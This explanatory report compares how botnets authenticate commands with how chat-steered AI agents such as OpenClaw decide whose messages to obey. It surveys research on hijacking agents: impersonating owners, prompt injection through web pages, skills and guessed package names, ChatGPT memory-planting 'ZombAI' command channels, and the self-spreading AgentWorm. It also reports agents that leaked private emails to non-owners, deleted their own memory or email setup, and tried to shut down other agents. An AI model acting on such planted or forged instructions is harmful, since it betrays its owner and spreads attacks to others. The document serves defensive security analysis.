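Several botnets have used RSA, which creates and checks signatures using remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the operator raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the bot raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the number the operator signed. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use a number hundreds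 of digits long that is very hard to factor.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, used RSA to protect its updates. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, reconstruct the procedure:

1. The operators calculate a hash of the program they want to distribute. A hash is a short number that changes if anything in the program changes.
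2. They encrypt the program, using the hash as the password.
3. They sign the hash with their private key and attach the signature to the encrypted program.
4. The bot recovers the hash from the signature with its public key, and uses it to decrypt the program.
5. It calculates the hash of the decrypted program for itself. If the two match, it runs the program, and otherwise it throws the program away.

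Conficker looked for these updates much as Torpig looked for its server, by calculating domain names, in this case 250 a day. Several groups worked out the formula and registered some of the names. They could then count the infected machines that contacted them, but they could not make those machines run anything, so they could not take over the botnet as had been done with Torpig.

In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) considered using Conficker's update system to send infected machines a cleaning program. This would have required breaking the RSA key or writing a cleaning program with the same hash as an update the operators had already signed. They judged both infeasible and worked on tools for detecting and removing the worm instead. The key in the original version was 1,024 bits long, about 300 digits, and the operators soon increased it to roughly 4,096 bits.

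Signatures also gave Conficker's operators more ways to deliver an update, because the bot checked the file, not its source. When another infected machine attacked a computer that already had the second version, Conficker.B, the bot looked in the attack for a download address and fetched the newer copy from there. A bot protected only by a password would be easy to steal if it accepted programs from unknown machines in this way. The third version exchanged files through a peer-to-peer network. According to SRI International, the research institute where Porras and colleagues worked, defenders had disrupted deliveries through the domain names but had no comparable way to disrupt the peer-to-peer network.

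A signature does not keep an order secret. In Conficker's case, anyone with the public key could recover the hash and use it to decrypt the program. A signature also doesn't show when the operator issued an order, so a stranger could record a genuine order and resend it unless it includes a date or serial number. The operator must also protect the private key, because whoever obtains it can command every bot.

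Simpler malware now uses signed orders too, not just elaborate worms. *Four Seconds to Botnet* (Husch, 2026) describes an attack on a decoy computer that Husch ran as an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center. Another machine, probably an infected Raspberry Pi, guessed the decoy's password, uploaded a 4.7-kilobyte script, ran it and disconnected within four seconds. The script killed competing malware, connected to six IRC networks and joined a channel to wait for orders. It contained an RSA key for checking that those orders came from the operator. The script then searched 100,000 random internet addresses for more machines to infect.

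The worm that spread by trying two passwords and took its orders over IRC checked those orders better than Torpig did. A stranger who finds the worm's channel can read the operator's messages but shouldn't be able to take over the botnet.

### Bot tokens as shared secrets

Telegram malware lost this protection. As with TeleRAT, every copy of the malware contains the bot token, and anyone who has the token can control the bot account. The token is sometimes easy to find. SonicWall's *Unpacking the Nursultan Client PyInstaller Telegram Malware* describes a program that steals Discord logins, takes webcam pictures, and stores its token as plain text.

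Someone who joined an IRC channel saw only messages sent after they joined, while someone with a Telegram bot's token can also read older ones. TeleRAT's token gave researchers only the previous 24 hours of messages, but Forcepoint's *Tapping Telegram Bots* describes how to recover a bot account's whole history by having Telegram forward the old messages to another account.

Forcepoint tried this on GoodSender, malware whose operator had used the same bot account for testing and for real attacks. The history began when the account went live on February 4, 2018, and included screenshots of the operator's development machine, the operator's internet address and other personal information. GoodSender reported its first victim on April 1 and its last on July 5. Forcepoint puts the total at at least 120, mostly in the United States.

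GoodSender created a new administrator account on each victim's computer, enabled remote logins, and sent the username and password to the Telegram chat. Forcepoint could read these credentials, but so could any criminal who extracted the token. A weak command channel makes an operator easier to investigate but can also expose victims to other attackers.

The method works on a larger scale too. Checkmarx's *How We Were Able to Infiltrate Attacker Telegram Bots* describes taking tokens from dozens of malicious software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download for their own projects. The bots' messages identified more than 2,000 machines, and some of the stolen files were still available. A few operators had set Telegram to forward new messages to their own server, which made the messages harder to read, but anyone with the token could cancel the forwarding or redirect it.

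The token doesn't give access to the operator's personal Telegram account, so a bot could check who sent each message and accept commands only from that account. The malware that CloudSEK, another security company, investigated seems to have had no such check. It was hidden in a free malware-building kit and infected the beginners who used it. CloudSEK extracted the token, read messages about 18,459 devices, and then used its own Telegram account to send the bot account a command to uninstall the malware. This removed the malware from machines that were online and received the message.

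Operators could sign their orders and still send them through Telegram, since a signature can be sent as text. Signatures would stop anyone else from commanding the bots, but not from reading their replies. Operators probably don't sign orders because they would need a separate program to do it and a private key on the phone they use.

### What one captured bot is worth

How bots check their orders largely determines what a defender can do to the rest of a botnet after capturing one bot and studying it for as long as necessary.

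| | Password on IRC | Bot token on Telegram | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The channel from the moment of joining, unless the server hides other users' messages | New messages, and often the account's full history | Orders that reach the captured bot |
| Forge | Yes, after seeing the operator log in | Yes, if the bots don't check who sent a message | No, if the key is long enough |
| Stop | Can order the bots to install other software or report elsewhere | Can redirect the account's messages, and may be able to order the bots to uninstall | Can only block the route, for example by registering domain names first |

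Defenders learned most of what they know about botnets from the cases in the two left-hand columns. Those operators were careless, so defenders could count victims, warn banks and occasionally identify the person giving the orders.

With an owner's agent, weak authentication helps attackers rather than defenders, because the owner is now the legitimate authority and an outsider who obtains a secret is the attacker. An agent on Telegram needs a bot token just as malware does, and Forcepoint warned that its method would also work against legitimate bots. It advised people to avoid Telegram bots altogether and to stay out of any group that contains one.

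The owner's token is safer than a botnet operator's because it is on one machine rather than copied onto thousands of other people's computers. But a program that can read its own configuration can also give it away, as the OpenClaw agent did in response to a forged email requesting the file. A thief who gets the token this way can read the messages between the owner and the agent, but still has to get past whatever check the gateway makes on the sender to give the agent orders.

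## How does a chat-steered agent decide whose messages to obey?

Suppose an agent receives a Telegram message asking it to delete a folder. Telegram has already checked that the sender is logged in to a particular account. The gateway checks that the message came from Telegram and that the account is on the allowlist, and then the model processes the text to determine what to do. An ordinary chat message has no signature from the owner, so the gateway has to rely on the platform to identify the sender. Conficker's bots, by contrast, could verify their operator's signature on an update, whatever route it took.

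| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The platform logs the sender in | The message came from a device with access to this account | Who was using the device |
| The gateway verifies the platform | The message passed through Telegram, Slack or another expected service | Whether the sender has any authority over the agent |
| The gateway looks up the sender | Someone with control of the gateway approved this account | Who wrote the text, and whether it is true |
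| The model reads the message | What the text appears to ask for | Whether the owner wants it |

### Logging in, and stolen accounts

Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a phone number. In a SIM swap, a thief persuades or bribes the phone company to move the victim's number to the thief's SIM card. Login codes sent by text message then go to the thief.

Malicious device linking gives an attacker access to a messaging account without involving the phone company. Messaging apps let a user add a computer by scanning a QR code with the phone, so an attacker can show the victim a code for the attacker's own computer and describe it as, say, an invitation to a group. After the victim scans it, the phone goes on working as before. Discord users usually log in with an email address and password instead, but malware such as the Nursultan Client can copy the saved login from a computer.

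A thief who takes over the owner's chat account gets past the gateway because the account is on the allowlist. The thief can then read the owner's conversations and use the agent, which may be able to run commands on the owner's computer. An extra password or PIN on the chat account stops most SIM swaps, since the texted code is no longer enough to log in. It may do less against a malicious QR code, because the owner approves the new device from a phone that is already logged in. The intruder's device would appear in the app's list of linked devices, but the owner has to check the list.

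Shapira and colleagues tested two of the six agents in their study, Doug and Mira, with a false report of account theft. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him. But they checked by asking Andy on Discord, and a thief who controlled that account would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

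The researcher then offered other proof, such as a photograph, and the agents refused that too. Doug objected that the sender should not get to choose what counts as proof. This is sensible, but an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control by talking to the agents and would have had to go to the machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as fully trusted, so an owner with access to the computer can remove the stolen account from the allowlist regardless of the model's output.

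### Verifying that a message came from the platform

When the gateway polls Telegram, it opens an encrypted connection to Telegram's servers, so an outsider has no obvious way to insert a message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also take messages from a chat app while a session is open on the owner's computer. Anthropic's *Channels reference* explains that its Telegram and Discord plugins poll for messages, so the owner doesn't have to expose a web address to the internet.

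A webhook works in the other direction. The owner gives the platform a web address, and the platform sends each new message there. Anyone else who finds the address can send requests to it too, so the receiving program needs a way to recognize the real ones. The platforms provide different ways:

- Slack shares a signing secret with the owner. It combines the secret with the time and the text of each request to calculate a code, and the gateway repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ.
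- Telegram includes a fixed secret string, which the owner chose, in every request. The string shows that the sender knows it but has no connection to the contents of the message.
- Discord signs each request with a private key, as Conficker's operators signed their updates, so a thief who breaks into the receiving computer finds nothing there that could forge one.

Slack also sends a challenge when the owner registers the address, but this only confirms that Slack can reach the server. OpenClaw doesn't receive Discord messages by webhook, so the project closes reports about missing Discord signature checks.

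OpenClaw has sometimes failed to check properly where messages came from. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. About a quarter of them, 119, concerned its connections to chat services. Of the 35 of these that they examined in more detail, ten described webhooks that OpenClaw accepted without properly verifying them. The connection to Twilio, a telephone and text-message service, had an option to skip verification for requests that seemed to come from the machine running OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation called this option "less secure", but Suwansathit and colleagues think it should have said "incorrect". They found that exceptions of this kind effectively switched verification off in real installations.

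A forged webhook is more dangerous than a message from a stranger's account because the forger can name anyone as the sender, including the owner, and the message will then pass the allowlist check.

### Pairing

OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes how an account gets onto the list. An unknown sender receives an eight-character pairing code that expires after an hour. Someone with access to the gateway then approves the request on the command line or a settings page. Each chat account the agent uses can have at most three requests waiting at once.

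Any stranger who writes to the agent receives a code, so the code cannot serve as a password. It does nothing until somebody approves it. An owner who reads the code on a phone and enters it on the computer shows that one person has access to both. If the owner approves someone else's code, the approval shows only that the owner agreed to it. An attacker could therefore get in by posing as a colleague and asking the owner to approve the request.

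If the installation has no "command owner" yet, approving a sender's code on the command line also gives the sender that role. The owner can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. Later approvals only permit direct messages. On the settings page, granting the role is a separate choice.

Anthropic describes much the same procedure for Claude Code. The owner sends the bot account a message, receives a code, approves it in the Claude Code session, and then closes the list so that nobody else can pair. From then on the plugin silently drops messages from other accounts. The owner doesn't need a code on iMessage, because the plugin finds the owner's addresses in the computer's message database. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator must turn the feature on before anyone can use it.

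An OpenClaw owner can also switch pairing off and accept only accounts already on the list, refuse all direct messages, or admit everyone. If the owner admits everyone, anyone who finds or guesses the bot account's name on Telegram can command the agent. OpenClaw recommends this setting only for agents meant to be public and given very limited tools.

### Why an account ID beats a display name

Chat platforms give each account a permanent ID, often a long number, and also let users pick a name. Names are easier to remember and to type into an allowlist, but users can change them, so an impostor could adopt a name that is on the list.

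Thirteen of the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined came from this mistake. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organizations can run themselves, OpenClaw compared the allowlist with both the permanent ID and the display name. If the owner had listed "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and pass the check. Telegram usernames are unique at any given moment, but people can give them up, so an owner who had listed a friend's username could authorize a stranger who claimed it later.

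OpenClaw's developers had let people be listed by Telegram username as a convenience. One of their automated tests checked that a listed username let its holder through. When they fixed the flaw, mostly by removing code, they reversed the test to check that it doesn't. They also wrote a repair tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each listed username and replaces the username with it. If a username had already changed hands, the tool would presumably save the wrong person's ID.

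The mistake kept turning up in OpenClaw. GitLab's March advisory, *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026), describes how OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so that two different names could match one entry on the list. Notices about changeable display names on four services followed in June and July: OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) for Discord, OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) for the messaging app Zalo, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) for Matrix, and OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* for Slack. OpenClaw had fixed the Slack and Zalo flaws in release 2026.5.3.

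Suwansathit and colleagues blame the program's structure. Developers wrote the connections to 15 chat services separately and chose each time which field identified the sender. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen flaws. The later advisories fit that diagnosis, although an advisory shows only that a flaw existed, not that anyone used it. OpenClaw still lets owners match Slack users by name, but the setting's name includes "dangerously", and OpenClaw advises keeping it off unless there is a real need.

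### Keeping the token and the allowlist away from the agent

An allowlist is of little use if the agent can edit it, because anyone who can influence the model can then ask to be added. OpenClaw used to let the model change any gateway setting that was not specifically forbidden. Since release 2026.4.23, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, the model may change only a short list of harmless settings, such as some prompt settings. According to the notice, OpenClaw's security design does not treat the model as trusted, even when the owner is talking to it. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which a program connected to the gateway with ordinary write permission could alter the allowlist, even though this should have required administrator rights.

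These fixes protect the official way of changing the settings, but an agent with an unrestricted shell might be able to read or edit the underlying files directly. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* found that OpenClaw kept login tokens and pairing credentials in unencrypted files, and recommended using the operating system's keychain instead. OpenClaw has since moved the pairing records into a database, which it tells owners to treat as sensitive. Claude Code saves its Telegram bot token in a file in the user's home folder, where other programs running under the same user account can normally read it. Suwansathit and colleagues list an advisory about OpenClaw writing Telegram bot tokens into its detailed logs, which an agent might well open while troubleshooting.

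Encryption alone doesn't help much if the agent can request the decrypted token. Running the agent's tools under a different user account from the gateway, or in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with its own files), is safer because commands chosen by the model can't open the gateway's files. The owner then has to grant the agent access to each folder it needs, which takes time and removes some of the appeal of an assistant that can reach everything.

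### What twenty researchers got the agents to do

All of these checks control whose messages reach the model. Shapira and colleagues let both owners and non-owners write to their agents on Discord and by email, so *Agents of Chaos* is mainly about what happens after a message gets through. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights.

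Doug and Mira did most of what a researcher named Natalie asked, though she was not their owner. They ran commands and listed, moved and created files, even when she gave no reason and the task did not benefit Andy. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy but disclosed Andy's private email address in the process.

Another researcher, Aditya, accused Ash of violating his privacy, said time was short, and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him. When he asked for the full text, Ash sent him nine of the emails. Jarvis refused to give him a Social Security number that was in its owner's mail. But when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it without removing the Social Security number, a bank account number or medical details.

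Non-owners could also do damage without stealing anything. Natalie asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting one email, so it wiped its own email setup, but the message stayed on the mail provider's server. A non-owner set Ash and Flux to answer each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

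In another case, Ash named a researcher, Alex, in a public post without his permission. Alex complained and rejected each apology as insufficient. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him the changes and finally agreed to leave the Discord server. After more than an hour, Ash's owner, Chris, told it to stay, and it agreed at once. The model evidently gave Chris's instructions more weight than Alex's, but until Chris intervened it had not checked whether Alex had any right to make these demands.

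In the impersonation case, a non-owner whom Ash had already refused changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused again. He then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted him because of his name and manner of writing. On his instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, its persona and its records of people, changed its own name, and gave him administrative access. After the two weeks, Natalie used the same trick to make Ash email a false accusation against a named person to all its contacts.

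The permanent ID was available in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the model can check the sender's ID against it in any conversation. An allowlist of IDs at the gateway would be more reliable, because it would have blocked the impostor's message before it reached the model.

One attack would have got past that allowlist once it was under way, because a sender check doesn't cover a web page that the agent reads from a link in its own memory. A researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. Negev could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" when agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. When Ash was reminded to check the date, it tried to get other agents to shut themselves down. It also removed people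 from the server because the document listed them as banned. Without being asked, it shared the link with another agent, a small step toward messages that spread by themselves.

The agents also resisted many requests. One refused every version of a request to spread hostile instructions or ignore its safety rules, including encoded text, text in an image, and more than 14 variations with fake administrator labels. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when Natalie described it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, though Aditya pointed out that it technically could. When Natalie asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused. The two later discussed the request on Discord, and Mira decided to refuse such requests from Natalie in future.

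The agents were fairly good at spotting text that looked like an attack, but did much worse with ordinary-sounding requests from the wrong person. A better model might catch more attacks by their wording, but it can't tell from the wording alone whether the sender is entitled to ask.

The study did not measure how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples, and several of them tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. OpenClaw also doesn't support sharing an agent in this way. Pairing and an ID allowlist would have blocked most of the Discord messages, but not the emails, which the agents were supposed to read and answer regardless of sender.

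Newer models still have this problem. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (September 2026) reports that a model told "I am your developer" can correctly reply that it has no way to verify this, yet may still treat the claim as established. The paper doesn't show anyone breaking into a system this way. It advises that applications never grant permission to use a tool based on a model's judgment of who is speaking.

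In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for hospitals' agents, the software around the model attaches the sender's identity to each message in a separate block and tells the model to trust only that block. It marks display names, quotations and forwarded text as untrusted. This would probably have exposed the false Chris. As *Caging the Agents* acknowledges, the labels only make a model less likely to follow hostile text, because the model can still ignore them.

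### Group chats and forwarded text

In a group chat, the room and the sender have different IDs. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID, because approving the room's would let every member put text into the session. OpenClaw keeps separate lists for direct messages and groups, and approval for one should not carry over to the other. But according to GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), in version 2026.2.25 someone approved only for direct messages on BlueBubbles, a bridge to iMessage, could also pass the group check.

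An owner can let everyone in a group use the agent, and OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes this as normal for a family or a team in a private room. Everyone who can give the agent orders then shares its access to files and tools. By default, all direct messages go into one ongoing conversation, which suits an owner who switches between a phone and a laptop. If several people can write to the agent, the model's input may include one person's messages when it answers another, so OpenClaw recommends a separate conversation for each sender.

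Text from a stranger can reach the model even if the stranger isn't allowed to give the agent orders. If someone who is not on the allowlist posts a hostile message in a group, the gateway ignores it. But if the owner then replies to that message and asks the agent to deal with it, the gateway passes along the quoted text, because OpenClaw by default keeps quotations, earlier messages in the thread and forwarded material as received. A stricter setting removes text from people who are not on the list, but the agent may then not understand what the owner is referring to. No setting of this kind helps if the owner copies the text into a new message, or asks the agent to read an email or a web page.

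At that point every identity check has worked correctly. The owner did send the message, but somebody else wrote part of it.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested two protective programs placed between four models and a tool for deleting data. With both running, no attack led to a deletion in 150 trials of each of three attack routes on each model. Authorized deletions went through in at least 149 of 150 trials for every model. One of the programs checked a code showing which trusted source had supplied each piece of text. However, if a trusted source passed on an attacker's text with a valid code, the check let it through, as designed. An agent that summarizes its owner's mail could easily become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf.

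### A signature doesn't make a claim true

A message from a verified sender can also be false. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) considers an agent that asks another agent to refund $120 and adds that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on the order. A signature proves which agent sent the request, but it is just as valid if the approval is false, whether because the agent read hostile text or because its model hallucinated the approval.

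Ghosh's remedy, which a working system has demonstrated on a small scale, is to attach evidence to each claim. A service outside the agent's control records events, such as Alice's approval or a software test result, in a log the agent can't write to. The agent sends the relevant records with its message. The receiver classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts a claim as proven based only on the agent's own report.

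Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. The system accepted ten lies, all of them claims that had once been true. In each case, the sender cited a passed test, but the software had since been changed and the test had then failed. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 in its plain form. Ghosh's models of six protocols already in use accepted between 504 and 712. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because Ghosh designed both it and the test, and A2A doesn't try to check messages' claims about past events.

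When an owner steers an agent by chat, such a log could show that they approved a particular payment, but not that an invoice they forwarded is legitimate, because the service records only what happens on its own side. Ghosh also states that a captured agent can still request anything its existing approvals allow.

### Confirmation and limited permissions

*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes verifying users' identities without relying on the chat platform. Each user signs every message, along with the time and a single-use number, with a secret key. The gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old by default, and it runs tools only for a limited time after a person sends a valid message. A thief with the owner's Telegram account but not the key could not give orders. But the standard Telegram app can't sign messages this way, so the owner would need another program to write to the agent, which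 defeats much of the purpose of using Telegram. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs would need an exception. Hostile text in an email could probably still do harm if the agent read it just after a genuine request.

Asking for confirmation is easier to add. When Claude Code needs permission to use a tool, it can send the request to the owner's phone as well as the computer. The owner replies yes or no with the request's five-letter code, and the first answer from either device counts. The code keeps an answer to one request from approving another. The owner also has to see what the agent is about to do. Older versions cut the preview of a command to 200 characters, which could have hidden a harmful ending. Newer versions show up to 3,500 characters of each part, and the beginning and end of any longer part.

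Asking the owner for approval helps against prompt injection, because an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't reply as the owner. It doesn't help against a stolen account if the request goes to the same chat, since the thief can give the order and then approve it. Anthropic warns that everyone on the allowlist can approve tool use, so an owner who adds a colleague gives them that power too. To protect against a stolen account, approval has to go through a second route that the chat account can't reach, such as the computer itself or another app with a separate login. This may be inconvenient for owners who use the agent while away from their computer.

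Confirmation also becomes less useful the more often an owner is asked for it, because people stop reading the requests. Claude Code reduces the number of requests by running read-only commands, such as listing files, without asking. OpenClaw goes much further and by default runs commands on the owner's machine without any approval. The project describes this as a deliberate choice for an installation with one trusted person.

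Permissions can also differ by sender. In OpenClaw, the command owner can change the configuration, while other approved people can only talk to the agent, which includes asking it to use its tools. Anyone the owner doesn't trust with those tools therefore needs a separate gateway. The owner then has two installations to maintain, and the agents no longer share what people tell them.

For an agent with a single owner, the simplest sensible setup is probably to allowlist one account ID, let the agent use read-only tools freely, and require confirmation outside the chat before it deletes files, sends them to a new address or changes who may command it. Most owners would see these confirmation requests only occasionally. Read-only tools still carry some risk because the agent can repeat a private file in a group chat, so its replies need limits too.

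## Can a message turn someone else's agent into a bot?

To use someone else's agent as a bot, an attacker needs lasting control of it. Tricking it into sending out one private file doesn't provide that. Hostile instructions have to get into the agent's context (entry) and still affect it after the conversation ends (persistence). The agent then has to collect new orders when the attacker's plans change. To build a botnet, the attacker also has to reach many agents (spread), either by leaving the instructions where many will find them or by making each captured agent pass them on.

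Researchers have demonstrated each of these steps, and one team combined them in a laboratory. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a botnet built purely by hijacking other people's agents.

### Leaving text where agents will find it

An attacker who poses as the owner gets into one agent at a time, while text on a web page can reach any agent that reads the page. Criminals already use this method. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, which doesn't require lasting control of the agent.

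A page that hardly anyone visits captures few agents, though, and breaking into a popular site is hard. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a way around this that exploits models' mistakes. When a user asks a coding agent to download a project by its short name, the model has to supply the full address, including the account that published the project. If the project is newer than the model's training data, the model often guesses. An attacker can find out which wrong addresses models tend to guess, register one and put hostile instructions there. The agent then fetches the instructions itself, so the attacker needs no chat channel, email address or other way to contact the victim.

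The researchers asked six models for the download command for ten projects from 2025 and five famous older ones, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong address 92.4 percent of the time for the recent projects and 0.9 percent for the old ones. In 27 percent of the answers about recent projects, the address included an account that did not exist, so anyone could have registered it.

They then tried the whole attack on nine products. With six coding assistants, they ran each setup 20 times and succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of runs. With OpenClaw and two related assistants, they used skills, which are add-on packages that the assistants install from a marketplace called ClawHub. They ran each of those setups 10 times and succeeded in 40 to 100 percent of runs. These rates are quite uncertain because there were so few runs. Four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about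 6 to 44 percent, and ten successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent.

No outsider's machine joined a botnet. The researchers published harmless copies and added the hostile parts only on their own computers, so GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks never scanned those parts. ClawHub replied that its checks would block a malicious release. Spira and colleagues cite another study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so the checks miss some.

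In the most serious version of the attack, the agent runs a program that gives the attacker a remote shell on the victim's computer. The attacker then has an ordinary bot and no longer needs the model. "Agentic botnet" therefore describes how an attacker would recruit the machines, while commanding them would work much as it has for twenty years.

A web search prevents most wrong guesses. In 1,381 runs of one coding assistant, the model gave the right address 93.4 percent of the time when it searched first and 0.9 percent of the time when it didn't. Agent makers could require that search. Most of the companies Spira and colleagues contacted, including GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw, replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security programs. Google filed a bug, and ClawHub was considering reserving the riskiest names.

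A field test in August 2026 gives better evidence that strangers' agents can be reached this way. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI agents navigate the site. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers examined these files on 6,214 domains and found 120 sites whose files pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and supplied packages that reported back when installed. The first report from inside a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages did nothing else, but a criminal's package could have installed a bot.

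### ChatGPT instances that collected orders

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated at Black Hat Europe in 2024 that an attacker can keep control of an agent and send it repeated orders. The blog's *AI Domination* calls a captured ChatGPT instance a "ZombAI".

ChatGPT can save facts about the user in long-term memory for later conversations. In the demonstration, a user had ChatGPT open a page on GitHub, and text on the page made ChatGPT save an instruction to check for new orders from then on. Rehberger had planned one check a day but set it to happen at the start of each conversation so that the audience could see it work. The orders were also on GitHub. Each had its own page because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had opened and would otherwise have reread an old order. Some orders planted false memories, such as that the user was 102 years old, and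 another had ChatGPT draw a picture based on them.

OpenAI's url_safe filter limited which websites ChatGPT could open while handling untrusted text. GitHub was on the approved list, so Rehberger could use it as free cover, as a botnet operator had used Twitter in 2009. To get data back, he needed a second approved site, because GitHub doesn't show its visitor logs to users. He found one in Microsoft's cloud storage, where customers can read the logs for their own accounts.

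A ZombAI is only partly a bot. It runs on OpenAI's servers, so the attacker gets no access to the victim's computer, and it acts only when the user is talking to it. OpenAI can also change the software for all its users at once, which no antivirus company could do for the machines in an IRC botnet.

OpenAI did so, but slowly. In May 2024 it closed a report about planted memories as a model safety issue, not a security one, according to Rehberger's earlier post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In September 2024 it fixed the flaw that let planted memories keep leaking a user's conversations. Rehberger reported the remote control in early October 2024. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* found that some loopholes in the approved list were still open. OpenAI added protections around August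 2025 that stopped the attacks shown at Black Hat, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the newer rule. ChatGPT opens a link automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address with someone's private data attached would be new, so ChatGPT looks for another source or asks the user first. The rule mainly keeps data from being sent back to an attacker. ChatGPT could presumably still open a page containing an attacker's instructions if the crawler had already found it, and OpenAI says the rule does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, through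 comments on websites. OpenAI had not fixed this problem when the advisory came out.

In *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, the security company Radware described an attack that sent commands to ChatGPT through the victim's own mailbox. ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail. Radware reported that a shared file could plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory to read a certain email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering anything else. The attacker could probably have changed the instructions by sending another email. Radware also showed how the attack might spread. ChatGPT collected addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same hostile email to each of them. Radware reported the flaws to OpenAI on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16.

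### AgentWorm

The attacker's server spread the attack in ZombieAgent, but AgentWorm, first called ClawWorm, is spread by the agents themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer and connected them with a program that imitated a shared chat. They wrote the worm into one agent's instruction file, AGENTS.md, then let that agent talk to others.

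The worm is ordinary text containing instructions for the agent to do something harmful at startup, keep the text in its instruction file, and pass it on to other agents in the chat. An infected agent can deliver the text by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill, or writing it directly into the chat. The researchers tried three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching an order from a web address. The last task creates a command channel that the agent pulls orders from, since an operator could change the order on the page without reinfecting the agent.

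They tested every combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent could make three attempts in each trial, with up to eight message exchanges per attempt. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the text, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and later included the text in its reply to a routine message. This happened in 63 percent of trials.

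| Model | Success after one attempt | Success after up to three |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Skills worked best, succeeding 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for text in the chat and 51 percent for web pages. Installing a skill normally involves following setup instructions, which may be why the agent was less likely to reject them.

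In these trials, "spread" meant that the agent repeated the text, which doesn't show that anyone else would have adopted it. The researchers tested adoption separately with 90 chains of up to five infections each. Chains averaged 4.8 infections with skills, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with chat text.

Persistence was the most reliable step. In all of a further 90 trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts. The agents carried out the harmful task again on 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route.

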